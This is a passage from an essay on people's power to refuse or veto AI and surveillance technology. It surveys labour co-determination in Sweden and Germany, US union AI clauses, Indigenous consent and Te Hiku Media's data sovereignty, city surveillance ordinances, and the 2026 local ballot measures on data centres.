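Sweden's general law, the *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976), requires an employer to open negotiations with the union before deciding on any significant change to the business or to members' working conditions. If local talks fail, the employer must also negotiate with the central union if asked. It may then decide alone, and Verksamt's *Trade unions and the Co-Determination in the workplace Act*, a guide for Swedish businesses, says the final decision is always the employer's. An employer with "extraordinary cause" can act first and negotiate later. One that skips the talks without such a cause owes compensation.

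The Swedish Act does give unions a veto over the use of outside labour. An employer must usually negotiate with the union before bringing in someone who won't be its employee. If the central union then declares that the plan may break the law or the collective agreement, or goes against accepted practice in the trade, the employer can't go ahead. The union can be liable for damages if it has no grounds for this declaration. A union might therefore veto a newspaper's plan to bring in a contractor's typesetters, but a newspaper that replaced its typesetters with a machine only had to negotiate.

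The Act encourages Swedish unions and employers to make agreements that hand some of the employer's decisions, including how to organise work, to employee representatives or a joint committee. If the two sides later disagree about what such an agreement means, the union's interpretation normally applies until a court decides. A union that asks for such an agreement and doesn't get one can generally strike for it, even after signing a deal on pay. A Swedish union could therefore acquire a veto over software, but only if the employer signed an agreement granting it.

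### A newspaper system that unions helped to design

In 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union set up the UTOPIA project, in which printers and researchers designed their own computer system for laying out newspapers. The system was meant to keep skilled work in the hands of printers and journalists. The project followed the collective resource approach, which held that a union that can only object will always be reacting to management, while one with its own experts can propose an alternative. Kraft and Bansler (1992) explain in *The Collective Resource Approach* that unions were to form their own study groups even when they had seats on management's project team, because their representatives there tended to become "hostages" without influence.

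Liber, a publishing company owned by the Swedish state, agreed to develop the system and install it first at the newspaper Aftonbladet. Project members were to help with the installation so that they could shape how people would work with the system. Aftonbladet's management refused to cooperate, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. The newspaper bought the technology but did not adopt the new way of organising work, which had been the reason for the project.

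A veto for the printers might not have saved the plan, because a veto protects what people already have and UTOPIA's designers wanted a new division of labour. The printers could have stopped Aftonbladet from using the equipment, but they couldn't have made it adopt that division, and the journalists would have wanted their own veto.

Kraft and Bansler conclude that the approach had little effect on everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Unions had "little or no authority to block any management initiatives", depending on the country. They could object formally if a new technology broke the collective agreement or threatened workers' health, safety or honour, and if talks failed, either side could call in an outside mediator. Danish employers only had to notify employees of a change and hear their response. Other studies that Kraft and Bansler cite found that local unions lacked time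 and knowledge and often got involved after management had made the important decisions. National unions were also wary, because they had spent decades building a cooperative relationship with employers. The union and employer federations cut the funding sharply once they realised they were paying for challenges to that relationship.

*Participatory AI* gives a more favorable account, in which Scandinavian workers set up democratic processes to influence automation and therefore resisted it less. The two accounts can be reconciled, since workers could influence how a firm automated without having any say over whether it did. Lower resistance also benefits the employer as much as the workers. Kraft and Bansler take most of their legal detail from Denmark, where union rights over technology seem to have been weaker than in Sweden, so their verdict fits some countries better than others.

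### Works councils and software that can monitor staff

German law goes further for technology that monitors employees. Staff in any establishment with five or more employees can elect a works council, which represents them inside the company and is separate from the unions. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the *Works Constitution Act* (2001) gives the council a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Under this right, the employer can act only if the council agrees, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

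The rule covers far more than cameras and time clocks, because it applies to any device that can monitor staff, whatever the employer bought it for. A call centre might buy an AI tool to summarise customers' calls. If the tool also records who took each call and how long it lasted, a manager could use it to compare staff, so the council has a say even if nobody plans to use it that way. According to Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), the rule covers any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible, so introducing AI regularly requires the council's agreement. Südwesttextil represents textile companies, which have no obvious motive to exaggerate the council's rights.

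If the call centre and its council can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair can break a tie. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers that conciliation can settle whether and how they deploy an AI tool, and that a council can ask a court for an injunction against a rollout that goes ahead without it.

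The council can hold up the project until somebody independent of the employer has decided. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, calls this power a veto, but the board can overrule the council. It might approve the call centre's tool on condition that managers never see figures for individuals, and the council would then have to accept it. The council's power is still close to what critics of unaccountable power ask for, and much more than Amsterdam's Participation Council had. It also changes the negotiations before anyone goes to a board. An employer that wants its software running by spring may well promise to delete the records after a month to avoid arguing about them until summer.

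A case in Hamburg shows how a company can fall outside the rule by staying out of its employees' use of AI. The employer published guidelines that allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work through a web browser. Employees had to open private accounts at their own expense, as Littler's *Does Works Council Have Say When Employees Use ChatGPT?* reports. The group works council asked the employer to block ChatGPT and, when the employer refused, applied for an interim injunction. The Hamburg Labour Court rejected the application on 16 January 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*.

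Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) gives the court's three main reasons: the employer had not installed ChatGPT on its devices, the employees were using their own accounts, and the company already had an agreement with the council about web browsers. The case would have been different if employees had used company accounts with usage records that managers could read. The ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings. Still, employers that would rather not negotiate now have a reason to leave their staff on private accounts, where they have less control over what staff paste into a chatbot.

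In large companies, several works councils may claim the same right. Bird & Bird's *Establishment of a conciliation committee for the introduction of an IT system* describes a dispute over cloud software for recording working hours at several companies in one group. It was unclear whether the general works council or the group works council was responsible, and in January 2025 the Cologne Regional Labour Court had to decide how to appoint a conciliation committee in such a case. The software wasn't AI, but a chatbot that a parent company buys for all its subsidiaries could cause the same confusion.

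The more serious gap concerns jobs. The monitoring rule protects staff from surveillance, but a tool that replaces them may not monitor anyone. Business Location Center notes that a company with more than 20 employees must negotiate with its council over whether and how to make a change in operations, and over a social plan for the staff. But if talks fail, the conciliation board can impose only the social plan, which typically means severance pay. A council can therefore hold up software that counts a translator's keystrokes more easily than software that does the translator's job. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from Germany's union federation DGB, calls for new, clear rules, including on co-determination, so that workers benefit from AI.

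### Clauses in American union contracts

American workplaces have no works councils, so unions have to win any power over technology in a contract. Kraft and Bansler were pessimistic about this in 1992 because only about 15% of American workers belonged to unions, and those unions had concentrated almost entirely on wages, hours, conditions and job security. Since then, several unions have used strikes to get contract clauses on AI and automation.

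Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 before reaching an agreement with the film and television studios. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. Video-game performers ended a nearly year-long strike in 2025. The clauses these three groups won give people quite different kinds of power.

| Contract | What the employer may not do | What it may still do | Kind of power |
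|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters (2023) | Require a writer to use generative AI to write, or hand a writer AI-generated material without disclosing it | Generate scripts itself, or forbid a writer to use AI | Individual right |
| Dockworkers (2025), full automation | Use equipment that works without any human involvement | Ask the union to change the contract | Veto until September 2030 |
| Dockworkers (2025), partial automation | Introduce the equipment before dealing with staffing and job protection | Introduce it once the two sides have agreed terms | Duty to bargain |
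| Video-game performers (2025) | Create a digital replica of a performer without informed consent | Hire a performer who does consent | Individual right |

Under the writers' contract, a studio can use a chatbot to write a first draft. If it asks a writer to rewrite that draft, it must disclose where the draft came from. The writer doesn't lose credit to the chatbot, because AI output doesn't count as a writer's work under the contract. These rules are valuable protections for writers' pay and reputation, but they don't stop the studio from using the system. The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year to discuss their use of generative AI. The union only reserved its right to object to studios training models on writers' scripts. The contract ran until 1 May 2026.

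Individual rights are also easy to wear down. A writer who declines to use AI, or a performer who refuses a digital replica, may lose the next job to someone who agrees. The performers' contract partly addresses this problem by letting them suspend their consent to new material made with their replicas while they are on strike. This individual right supports the collective action by preventing a company from using the replicas to keep production going.

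Only the dockworkers' ban on full automation is a veto. The port employers can't lift it during the contract unless the union agrees. But a union can sell its agreement. Suppose a driverless crane would save a port $10 million a year and cost its dockworkers $4 million in wages. The port could offer them $6 million and both sides would be better off, so a union concerned only with pay would accept. The veto would then make the crane more expensive for the port but wouldn't keep it out. Selling agreement is a good use of a veto if the objection is to lost wages. It works badly for an objection like that of the families in Allegheny County who said that poverty is not a sign of danger, because no payment would make the score more acceptable on that ground.

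A contract also covers only the people the union represents. Caseworkers with a strong union could negotiate a ban on risk scores, perhaps to avoid being blamed for overruling one, and the parents would benefit by accident. But the caseworkers could trade the ban for a pay rise a few years later, and the parents would have no part in either decision.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples claim a say on another basis. They governed themselves before the states that now surround them existed, so they don't see themselves as just one of a state's interest groups. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, recognises their right to self-determination and sets a standard of *free, prior and informed consent*. Consent is free if nobody has used force or pressure to get it, prior if it comes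 before the decision, and informed if the people know what the project involves.

Article 19 applies the standard to laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples. States must "consult and cooperate in good faith" with them through their own representative institutions "in order to obtain" their consent before acting. Article 32 uses nearly the same words for projects that affect their lands, territories and other resources. A new law on scoring Indigenous families for risk would fall under article 19, and cameras across a people's hunting grounds would probably fall under article 32.

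Governments and Indigenous peoples have argued ever since about whether a state that consults in good faith may proceed if the people consulted refuse. On the weaker reading, consent is the aim of the consultation, and a state that has honestly tried to get it may go ahead without it. The United States took this view when it announced its support for the Declaration in 2010, saying that it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement.

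The wording gives this reading some support. Article 10 provides that no relocation of Indigenous peoples "shall take place" without their consent, so a government that seeks consent and doesn't get it cannot go ahead. The drafters could have repeated the phrase if they had wanted the same rule for every mine and every law. The history of article 32 also supports this reading. A 1994 draft gave Indigenous peoples the right to *require* that states obtain their consent to a project, and the final text dropped that right.

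Those who favour the stronger reading reply that consent means nothing if whoever asks for it can ignore a refusal. They also argue that articles 19 and 32 must be read consistently with the right to self-determination in article 3, which a people can hardly exercise if it can't keep a dam off its own land.

Courts and UN experts have mostly settled on a position between mere consultation and a general veto, in which a refusal carries more weight when more is at stake. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a large development project with a major impact on the people's territory requires their consent as well as consultation. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that article 19 gives no general veto, but that there is a strong presumption against adopting a measure without a people's agreement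 if it would directly and significantly affect their life or territory.

This sliding scale makes sense, but the state that wants the project usually decides how serious its impact is. A government could describe cameras in a forest as a minor measure for protecting wildlife, though the women who used the forest at Corbett would have disagreed. The scale protects a people reliably only if a court or another independent body assesses the impact.

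The Declaration is also not a treaty, so its force in a particular country depends largely on national law. A state can adopt the strong reading in its own law, as the Philippines did ten years before the Declaration. Its Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 bars government agencies from licensing a project on ancestral land until the people concerned have consented. This gives the group a veto before approval, and a group that does not respond is treated as having refused.

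Neither article was written with language models in mind. Training a model on recordings of a people's language need not affect their land, and a private company can do it without any government's permission. Article 31 is more relevant because it recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. But it is addressed to states and gives a people no direct way to stop a company on another continent.

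### Te Hiku Media and the 300 hours

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, relied on holding the recordings of its community's speech rather than on international law. In 2018 it wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language, but no suitable collection of speech existed, so it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that the community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition and grammar assistants.

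Companies would have found such a collection useful, and many people in AI research expect data to be shared openly, but Te Hiku and the speakers refused to hand over the recordings. They argued that commercial developers with no connection to the language would otherwise shape its future through the tools they built. Te Hiku and the speakers allowed the recordings to be used only in projects that Māori built themselves and that benefited Māori people directly and primarily. This applies *Māori data sovereignty*, the principle that Māori should govern data that comes from them or concerns them. Te Hiku's licence accordingly treats the broadcaster as a guardian of the recordings and not as their owner.

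Birhane and colleagues count Te Hiku's refusal as itself a form of participation. It was unusually effective because it didn't depend on persuading anybody. A company that wanted the recordings needed Te Hiku's cooperation and couldn't get it. The parents in Allegheny County had nothing similar to withhold, since the county already held the records it based its score on.

Te Hiku then built its own speech recognition. By 2024 its model transcribed te reo with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. Te Hiku kept its data away from technology companies but still used their products, training the model on Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's free software. The UTOPIA printers had wanted something similar, a system that suited its users and that they controlled. Te Hiku achieved this largely because it was its own employer, so there was no separate management that could buy the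 technology and discard the rest of the plan.

By contrast, a network of African researchers chose to share its data and tools. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane, which works on machine translation for languages that the industry has neglected. Participants voted on meeting agendas and could object to or veto proposals. They produced 46 translation benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. But they had little control over what others did with the results. Birhane and colleagues admire the project but warn that companies with more computing power could take its data and tools and make most of the money from them.

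### What withholding data can still prevent

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 1,380 of those hours were labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's speakers had recorded. The true amount may be smaller, because the labels were assigned by software that mislabelled much English audio as Welsh. Still, Whisper could recognise some Māori, and OpenAI had needed nothing from Te Hiku to build it. Te Hiku's staff protested that nobody had asked Māori for permission.

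A company that is refused a collection of recordings can still build a system for the language from other data, so the effect of the refusal depends on what else the company can find. Suppose that a company's model, trained on the web, gets 30 words in every 100 of Māori wrong, and that Te Hiku's recordings would reduce this to 10. Schools and broadcasters then have a good reason to use Te Hiku's software instead. If a later model learns enough from other languages to get only 12 words wrong, the refusal leaves it just two errors per 100 words worse than it would be with the recordings. The power to withhold data weakens as developers need less of that data, even if nobody overrules the people who hold that power.

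The web may have very little recorded speech from elders who grew up with a particular dialect, and what it has seldom comes with a careful transcript. A community that keeps such recordings private can also use them to test a company's model. If the company has never had the recordings, it can't have trained the model on them, so the test shows how well the model understands the community's speakers. The community can then publish the errors.

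Holding data back works best before anyone has published it. Te Hiku could set terms for recordings on its own servers, but it can't do much about a video that a Māori speaker has posted on a public website, or about copies a company has already made. Its licence binds people who accept it to get access, but a program can collect audio automatically without anyone accepting the licence. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Article 11 of the UN Declaration calls on states to provide redress, but only after someone has taken a people's cultural or intellectual property without their consent.

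Communities are in an even weaker position with the largest models. *Participatory AI* concedes that training a foundation model, a general model on which developers build other products, takes more money and computing power than any community-based process can realistically provide. It concentrates on those products instead. Te Hiku's refusal still has some effect on them. A firm that wants to adapt a general model into a Māori tutor for schools needs accurate recordings, teachers who will work with it and some standing among Māori families, and it can't get the teachers or the standing from the web.

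## Public approval of surveillance systems and data centres

Te Hiku could turn companies away because they needed its recordings. A police department that wants street cameras needs nothing from the people they film, and it may not have to ask their elected council. Some American cities have passed ordinances (local laws) that require the council to vote in public before the police buy surveillance technology. In 2026, residents of several dozen towns also voted directly on data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models.

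### How a surveillance ordinance works

Campaigners call these laws Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had passed some version, according to Pandey and Saxena. The details differ, but a police department that wants to buy drones, for example, must take roughly these steps.

1. *Proposal.* The department writes a policy on what it may use the drones for, and an impact report. The City of San Diego requires the report to cover how the technology works, where the department will use it, what it costs and what the alternatives are.
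2. *Review.* In cities with a privacy board, the board discusses the proposal at a public meeting and makes a recommendation.
3. *Hearing.* The council publishes the documents and hears from residents. One draft by the City of Oakland (2017) required at least 15 days' notice.
4. *Vote.* The council may approve the drones only if it finds that their benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Without its approval, the department can't buy them.
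5. *Annual report.* The department reports each year on how it has used them.

The department has to justify its drones, and it cannot have them unless the council approves. In an ordinary consultation, by contrast, a project can go ahead if nobody responds. Whether the rule applies depends on the kind of technology, not its price. Another draft by the City of Oakland (2017) covered grant-funded equipment, which a department might otherwise accept as free money, and extended a similar review to technology the city already had.

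The test in the fourth step resembles the summing of benefits that Bondi and colleagues criticised. Drones might pass it by making most residents slightly safer, even if the police fly them mainly over one neighbourhood. The ordinances partly guard against this by also requiring the council to find that the proposal protects civil rights and civil liberties. Berkeley's ordinance (City of Berkeley, 2018) goes further by also requiring the council to find that no feasible alternative would be about as useful and do less harm to those rights. Councillors must therefore consider alternatives such as street lighting or extra patrols before they approve a camera.

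### Oakland's commission and council

Oakland's rules grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned surveillance hub for the port and the city. CityLab (2019) reports that emails later revealed that the centre's real purpose was to spy on protesters, and that the city reduced the project's scope. The council then appointed a temporary committee to write rules for the centre. The committee concluded that the city needed a permanent body because the technology would keep changing.

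*Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (DeVries, 2015) set out the city staff's proposal for a commission of nine members, whom the mayor would appoint and the council would approve. The council established the commission in January 2016. Its chair, Brian Hofer, described it as the first municipal privacy commission in the country, according to GovTech's *Does Your City Need a Local Privacy Commission*.

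The commission spent 18 months drafting a surveillance ordinance, which the council adopted unanimously in May 2018. The City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018) highlights the ordinance's protections for whistleblowers and its ban on the city signing non-disclosure agreements, which stops vendors from making secrecy a condition of the sale.

Under the ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation before it votes, but doesn't have to follow it. Even if all nine commissioners oppose a system, a majority of the council can approve it, provided that the council makes the required findings. The commission and Amsterdam's Participation Council both only advise, but the commission is in a better position because the law guarantees that it will hear about a system before the city buys it.

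Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland with "a binding no", and a refusal does bind the police. But elected councillors decide whether to refuse, and the people a camera will watch most can only try to persuade them. Brooks, who valued public participation but would have left decisions to officials, could have supported this arrangement.

The commission also depends on the police for its information, because the department that wants a system writes the impact report on it. In 2021 the organisation Secure Justice sued, claiming that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by failing to hand over documents the commission had requested. The nine commissioners were volunteers with no full-time staff to follow up requests with city departments. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the question in Oakland had moved from whether officials would acknowledge opposition to whether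 they would obey the law. That is still progress for the opponents, because they could sue over a breach of the ordinance but not over a city's failure to take their feedback seriously.

Oakland has also refused whole categories of technology. The City of Oakland's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) bars the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, including face recognition, regardless of vendor.

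### Detroit's vote after three years of use

Detroit's police already had face recognition when the city council first voted on it. Project Green Light is a network of cameras, many at petrol stations and shops, that send live video to the police. In 2017 the department signed a contract with DataWorks Plus to add face recognition to the network, without public input or the council's approval.

A coalition of civil rights groups campaigned against the contract at several council hearings. At the last, on 29 September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told councillors that Detroit was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Councilmember James Tate, who voted for the extension, said that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available".

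Councillors could have ended the use of face recognition that day, so the hearing was more than a consultation. But the police had already been using the system for three years. Councillors who doubted its value would have had to take a tool away from detectives. If a murder followed, that decision would be harder to defend than a decision not to buy the system in the first place.

The campaign led the council to pass the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in 2021. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. But in emergencies, which the ordinance calls "exigent circumstances", the police may continue or expand their use of a system without the council's approval. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the approval process moves to a closed session. Petty predicted that the police would repeatedly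 extend their own permission. Pandey and Saxena don't show that this has happened, but they describe nothing in the ordinance that would prevent it.

| | Oakland under its ordinance | Detroit, 2017 to 2020 | Detroit since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest point at which the council can refuse | Before the city buys the system or accepts a grant for it | At the contract's renewal, after three years of use | Before the city deploys a new system |
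| Who advises the council | A commission outside the police | Residents who speak at hearings | Residents who speak at hearings |
| Emergencies | An exception, which organisers criticised from the start | No ordinance to suspend | An exception that the police define |

### Licence-plate readers and the limits of local approval

Automatic licence-plate readers photograph every passing car and record the time and place. They became controversial in 2025, after journalists reported that local police had searched the records of Flock Safety, a large supplier, on behalf of federal immigration agents. Austin let its programme lapse that June. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in August, after a state audit found that the company had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Cambridge, Massachusetts, first paused its cameras and then ended the contract in December, after discovering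 that Flock had installed two more without the city's knowledge.

Oakland's council, by contrast, approved a new contract with Flock in December 2025 by seven votes to one, although the privacy commission had not supported it. This did not breach the ordinance, since the commission had given its advice. The councillors had to answer to all of Oakland's voters, many of whom were worried about crime.

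Denver's council unanimously rejected a two-year extension of the city's Flock camera contract in May 2025. The mayor kept the cameras running with shorter extensions that didn't need the council's approval. A council that can reject only large contracts has much less power than one whose approval is required to use the technology, whatever the contract costs.

Counts of how many proposals councils have approved and refused under surveillance ordinances are hard to find. Even a good count would be hard to interpret. Suppose a police department proposes 20 systems and the council approves them all. The councillors may have approved whatever the police wanted, or the police may have dropped another ten that they expected the council to refuse. A useful count would include proposals that departments withdrew or changed after a hearing.

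Voters and higher levels of government can also weaken local review. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved a measure that lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have responded to opposition to AI infrastructure by moving to override local review by law. A state can generally take away a city's power to reject a system.

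### The measures of 3 November 2026

Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first referendum against data centres in April 2026, and residents voted by about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures on data centres, and a majority favoured tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

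At the midterm elections on 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

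These votes gave residents very different amounts of power. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes bans, moratoriums (temporary bans) and advisory questions.

| Place | What voters decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbury, Ohio | To ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | Binding |
| Piqua, Ohio | To ban data centres outright | Binding |
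| A city in Wisconsin | To require a vote on any development costing over $450 million | Binding, project by project |
| A community in New Jersey | Not to support data centres | Advice to officials |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Not to add a review of industrial projects | Existing rules stay |

So only some of the industry's 40 defeats were vetoes, and Sunbury's measure is one of them. 1808Delaware (2026) reports that the measure adds a section to the city's charter, the local equivalent of a constitution, under the heading "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center". Changing an Ohio city's charter takes another vote of its residents, so the council can't lift the ban by itself if a developer makes a generous offer.

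The Wisconsin measure appears to be the one in Janesville that Ballotpedia (2026) describes. A developer had proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings on the site of a former General Motors plant. Under the measure, a project can't go ahead without residents' approval, so they can accept one and turn down the next. Sunbury's ban is simpler, but it also excludes a data centre that residents might have liked. Janesville will still have to decide what counts as one project, because otherwise a developer could stay below the limit by splitting an $8 billion campus into 18 equal parts.

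In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Everyone in the city could expect to live near the data centre. Parents in Allegheny County could in principle have campaigned to vote out the officials responsible for the risk score, but families under investigation are a small minority of the electorate there.

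### Getting a vote in Trenton and Ashville

Residents of Trenton, Ohio, had to go to court before they could vote on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. A developer, Prologis, was building a 250-megawatt data centre on former farmland in the city's industrial park. In July 2026 a residents' group submitted a petition for the ban, and the county's elections board found 336 of the signatures valid.

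The law required signatures from "ten percent of the electors". The group took this to mean 10% of the 1,277 people who had voted in the last city election, or 128 signatures. The city council took it to mean 10% of all 8,197 registered voters, or 820 signatures, and rejected the petition in early August. The state's supreme court, which had settled the same point in 1996, sided with the residents, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports.

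The court allowed the council to hold a special election later instead of using the November ballot. According to WCPO (2026), the county prosecutor's office then told the council by letter that it still had time to make the November date, and the council put the ban on that ballot. A campaigner told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that about 70% or more of voters supported the ban.

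The signature rule allows under 2% of registered voters to force a vote. Their signatures only put the question on the ballot, and everyone else can still vote no.

The ban came too late to stop the data centre that had provoked it, which was already under construction. Barry Blankenship, who led the campaign and lives half a mile from the site, said the ban would stop only later ones, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Like Detroit's council, Trenton's residents got their vote only after the disputed project was under way.

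In Ashville, another Ohio community, the village council tried to prevent a referendum by declaring an emergency when it approved terms for two data centre buildings and an 800-megawatt gas plant in April 2026. The declaration let the plans start immediately, and Ohio law doesn't allow a referendum to overturn an emergency resolution. One resident, Brian Meyers, learned of the project from the back of his water bill.

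The Ohio Supreme Court found that Ashville had not shown there was an emergency (Sivaraman, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court allows Ashville referendum against data center project*). One of the council's reasons repeated the wording of the law, and the other, that delay would be unnecessary, could apply to almost any measure. The judges wanted to know why the project could not wait 30 days. Detroit's ordinance would be much stronger if the police had to answer a similar question before someone independent.

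The ruling didn't guarantee a vote, because the county's elections board could still reject the petition on other grounds. Meyers said that if people voted for the data centre, "then so be it". He was asking for the village's voters to decide, not for the people who lived closest to have a veto.

State law helped the residents in both towns, but it could also take the decision away from them. A campaign group wants to amend Ohio's constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. The proposal missed the 2026 ballot, and its supporters hope to put it to voters in 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*. The ban would stop a large data centre even in a town whose residents had voted to approve it.

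### The voters' reasons and the developers' case

Trapnell lists worries about electricity and water supplies, the amount of land data centres occupy, and noise from their cooling systems and generators. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up their utility bills when canvassers came to the door. Mahoney also connects the votes to older campaigns by Black residents against industrial pollution. In Memphis, for example, local groups had protested about pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight. They wanted protection from the fumes and a say in whether companies could build such facilities near them at all.

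Some people objected to how officials had treated them. Blankenship complained that elected councillors were ignoring the safeguards residents had asked for. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among voters' concerns, alongside electricity costs and the rapid expansion of AI.

Developers and their supporters point to jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property taxes. Ohio's largest business organisation estimated that data centres contributed more than $9 billion to the state's economy in a year, according to *Voters pushed back on data centers* (Kasler, 2026). That is roughly 1% of the state's output. This is a serious argument at the level of the state, which has more than 200 data centres, but the figure doesn't show what any one town would gain.

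Trenton's residents could roughly estimate the tax revenue from the data center. WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reports that the city agreed to exempt each new building on the site from 75% of its property tax for 15 years. If a building would normally owe $4 million a year, the developer would pay $1 million. The city would still collect more than it would from a soybean field, but much less than people might assume from the size of the investment. A resident could reasonably decide that the revenue wasn't worth the noise.

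Opponents of the measures also warned that they would block other projects. Grove City's proposal restricted large developments in general, and Geniusz (2026) reports in *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent large developments* that critics argued this could harm growth unrelated to data centres. Voters passed it anyway. A ban that names only data centres avoids this problem, but developers can then dispute whether a project counts as a data centre.

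Voters probably heard the industry's side. Ruddock reports that groups with ties to AI investors and executives spent millions of dollars on the elections, and that one of them spent heavily in Ohio. Opposition in Ohio also went beyond the elections, as the state already had 125 local moratoriums on data centres (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

### Is a vote on a building a judgement on AI?

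Blankenship said he wanted to ban data centres "because of its location, not about what it is". The site was close to a school, a park and several neighbourhoods, so he might have voted the same way on a cement works. Sunbury's and Trenton's measures are consistent with this, because they limit electricity rather than what the computers do. Both cities would allow a 20-megawatt building full of AI chips but prohibit a 30-megawatt one that stored photographs.

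Location can't explain all of the opposition. In a poll the month before the election, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell, and most of them can't have lived near a proposed site. They may have been thinking of their electricity bills, which a data centre across the state could also raise. Sivaraman reports that Blankenship's own campaign targeted the very large data centres that companies increasingly use for AI, and that Blankenship cited the pollution from xAI's as a warning.

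National polling has the same ambiguity. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second question combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many of these voters were thinking about AI itself. A voter may use a chatbot every day and still oppose a data centre nearby, or dislike AI but vote for a data centre because the town needs the tax revenue.

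At most, the results show that large majorities in these towns rejected the terms on which companies wanted to build there. Voters had good information about some of those terms, since they could look up the tax exemption and visit a town that already had a data centre. The ballot didn't cover whether a benefits office should use a model to pick out suspected fraud, and voters had no particular reason to consider that question.

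The votes may still affect AI development. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If enough places refuse, companies will have less computing power or pay more for it, even if voters were thinking only about noise and water. But a company that can't build in Ohio can build elsewhere and offer the same model to Ohio's employers and public agencies. Trenton's residents can now block a large data centre in their city, but they would need a separate power to stop city offices from using a risk score.

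## Who may refuse, and what refusal costs others

Trenton's residents didn't have to argue about who could vote on data centres, because the city already had borders and a register of voters. Most AI systems have no existing electorate. If a hospital promises that the people affected by a new tool may refuse it, somebody has to decide who those people are, and that choice may determine the result. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. A vote can't solve it, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* quotes the theorist Frederick Whelan, who held that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and so can't settle the "logically prior matter" of who belongs to the group.

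### Everyone who is affected

The obvious answer to who may refuse an AI system is everyone whom the decision affects. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces this idea to Justinian's code of Roman law and quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he pointed out some awkward results. People in one city might get a vote on schools but not on zoning, depending on how each decision affected them, and those who paid more tax might claim more influence. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections.

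The meaning of "affected" is also unclear. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone, and whether all interests count or only important ones. Nobody can list the people a decision actually affects before the vote, since that depends on what the voters decide. The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore concluded in 2007 that everyone a decision might affect should have a vote, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then draws no boundaries.

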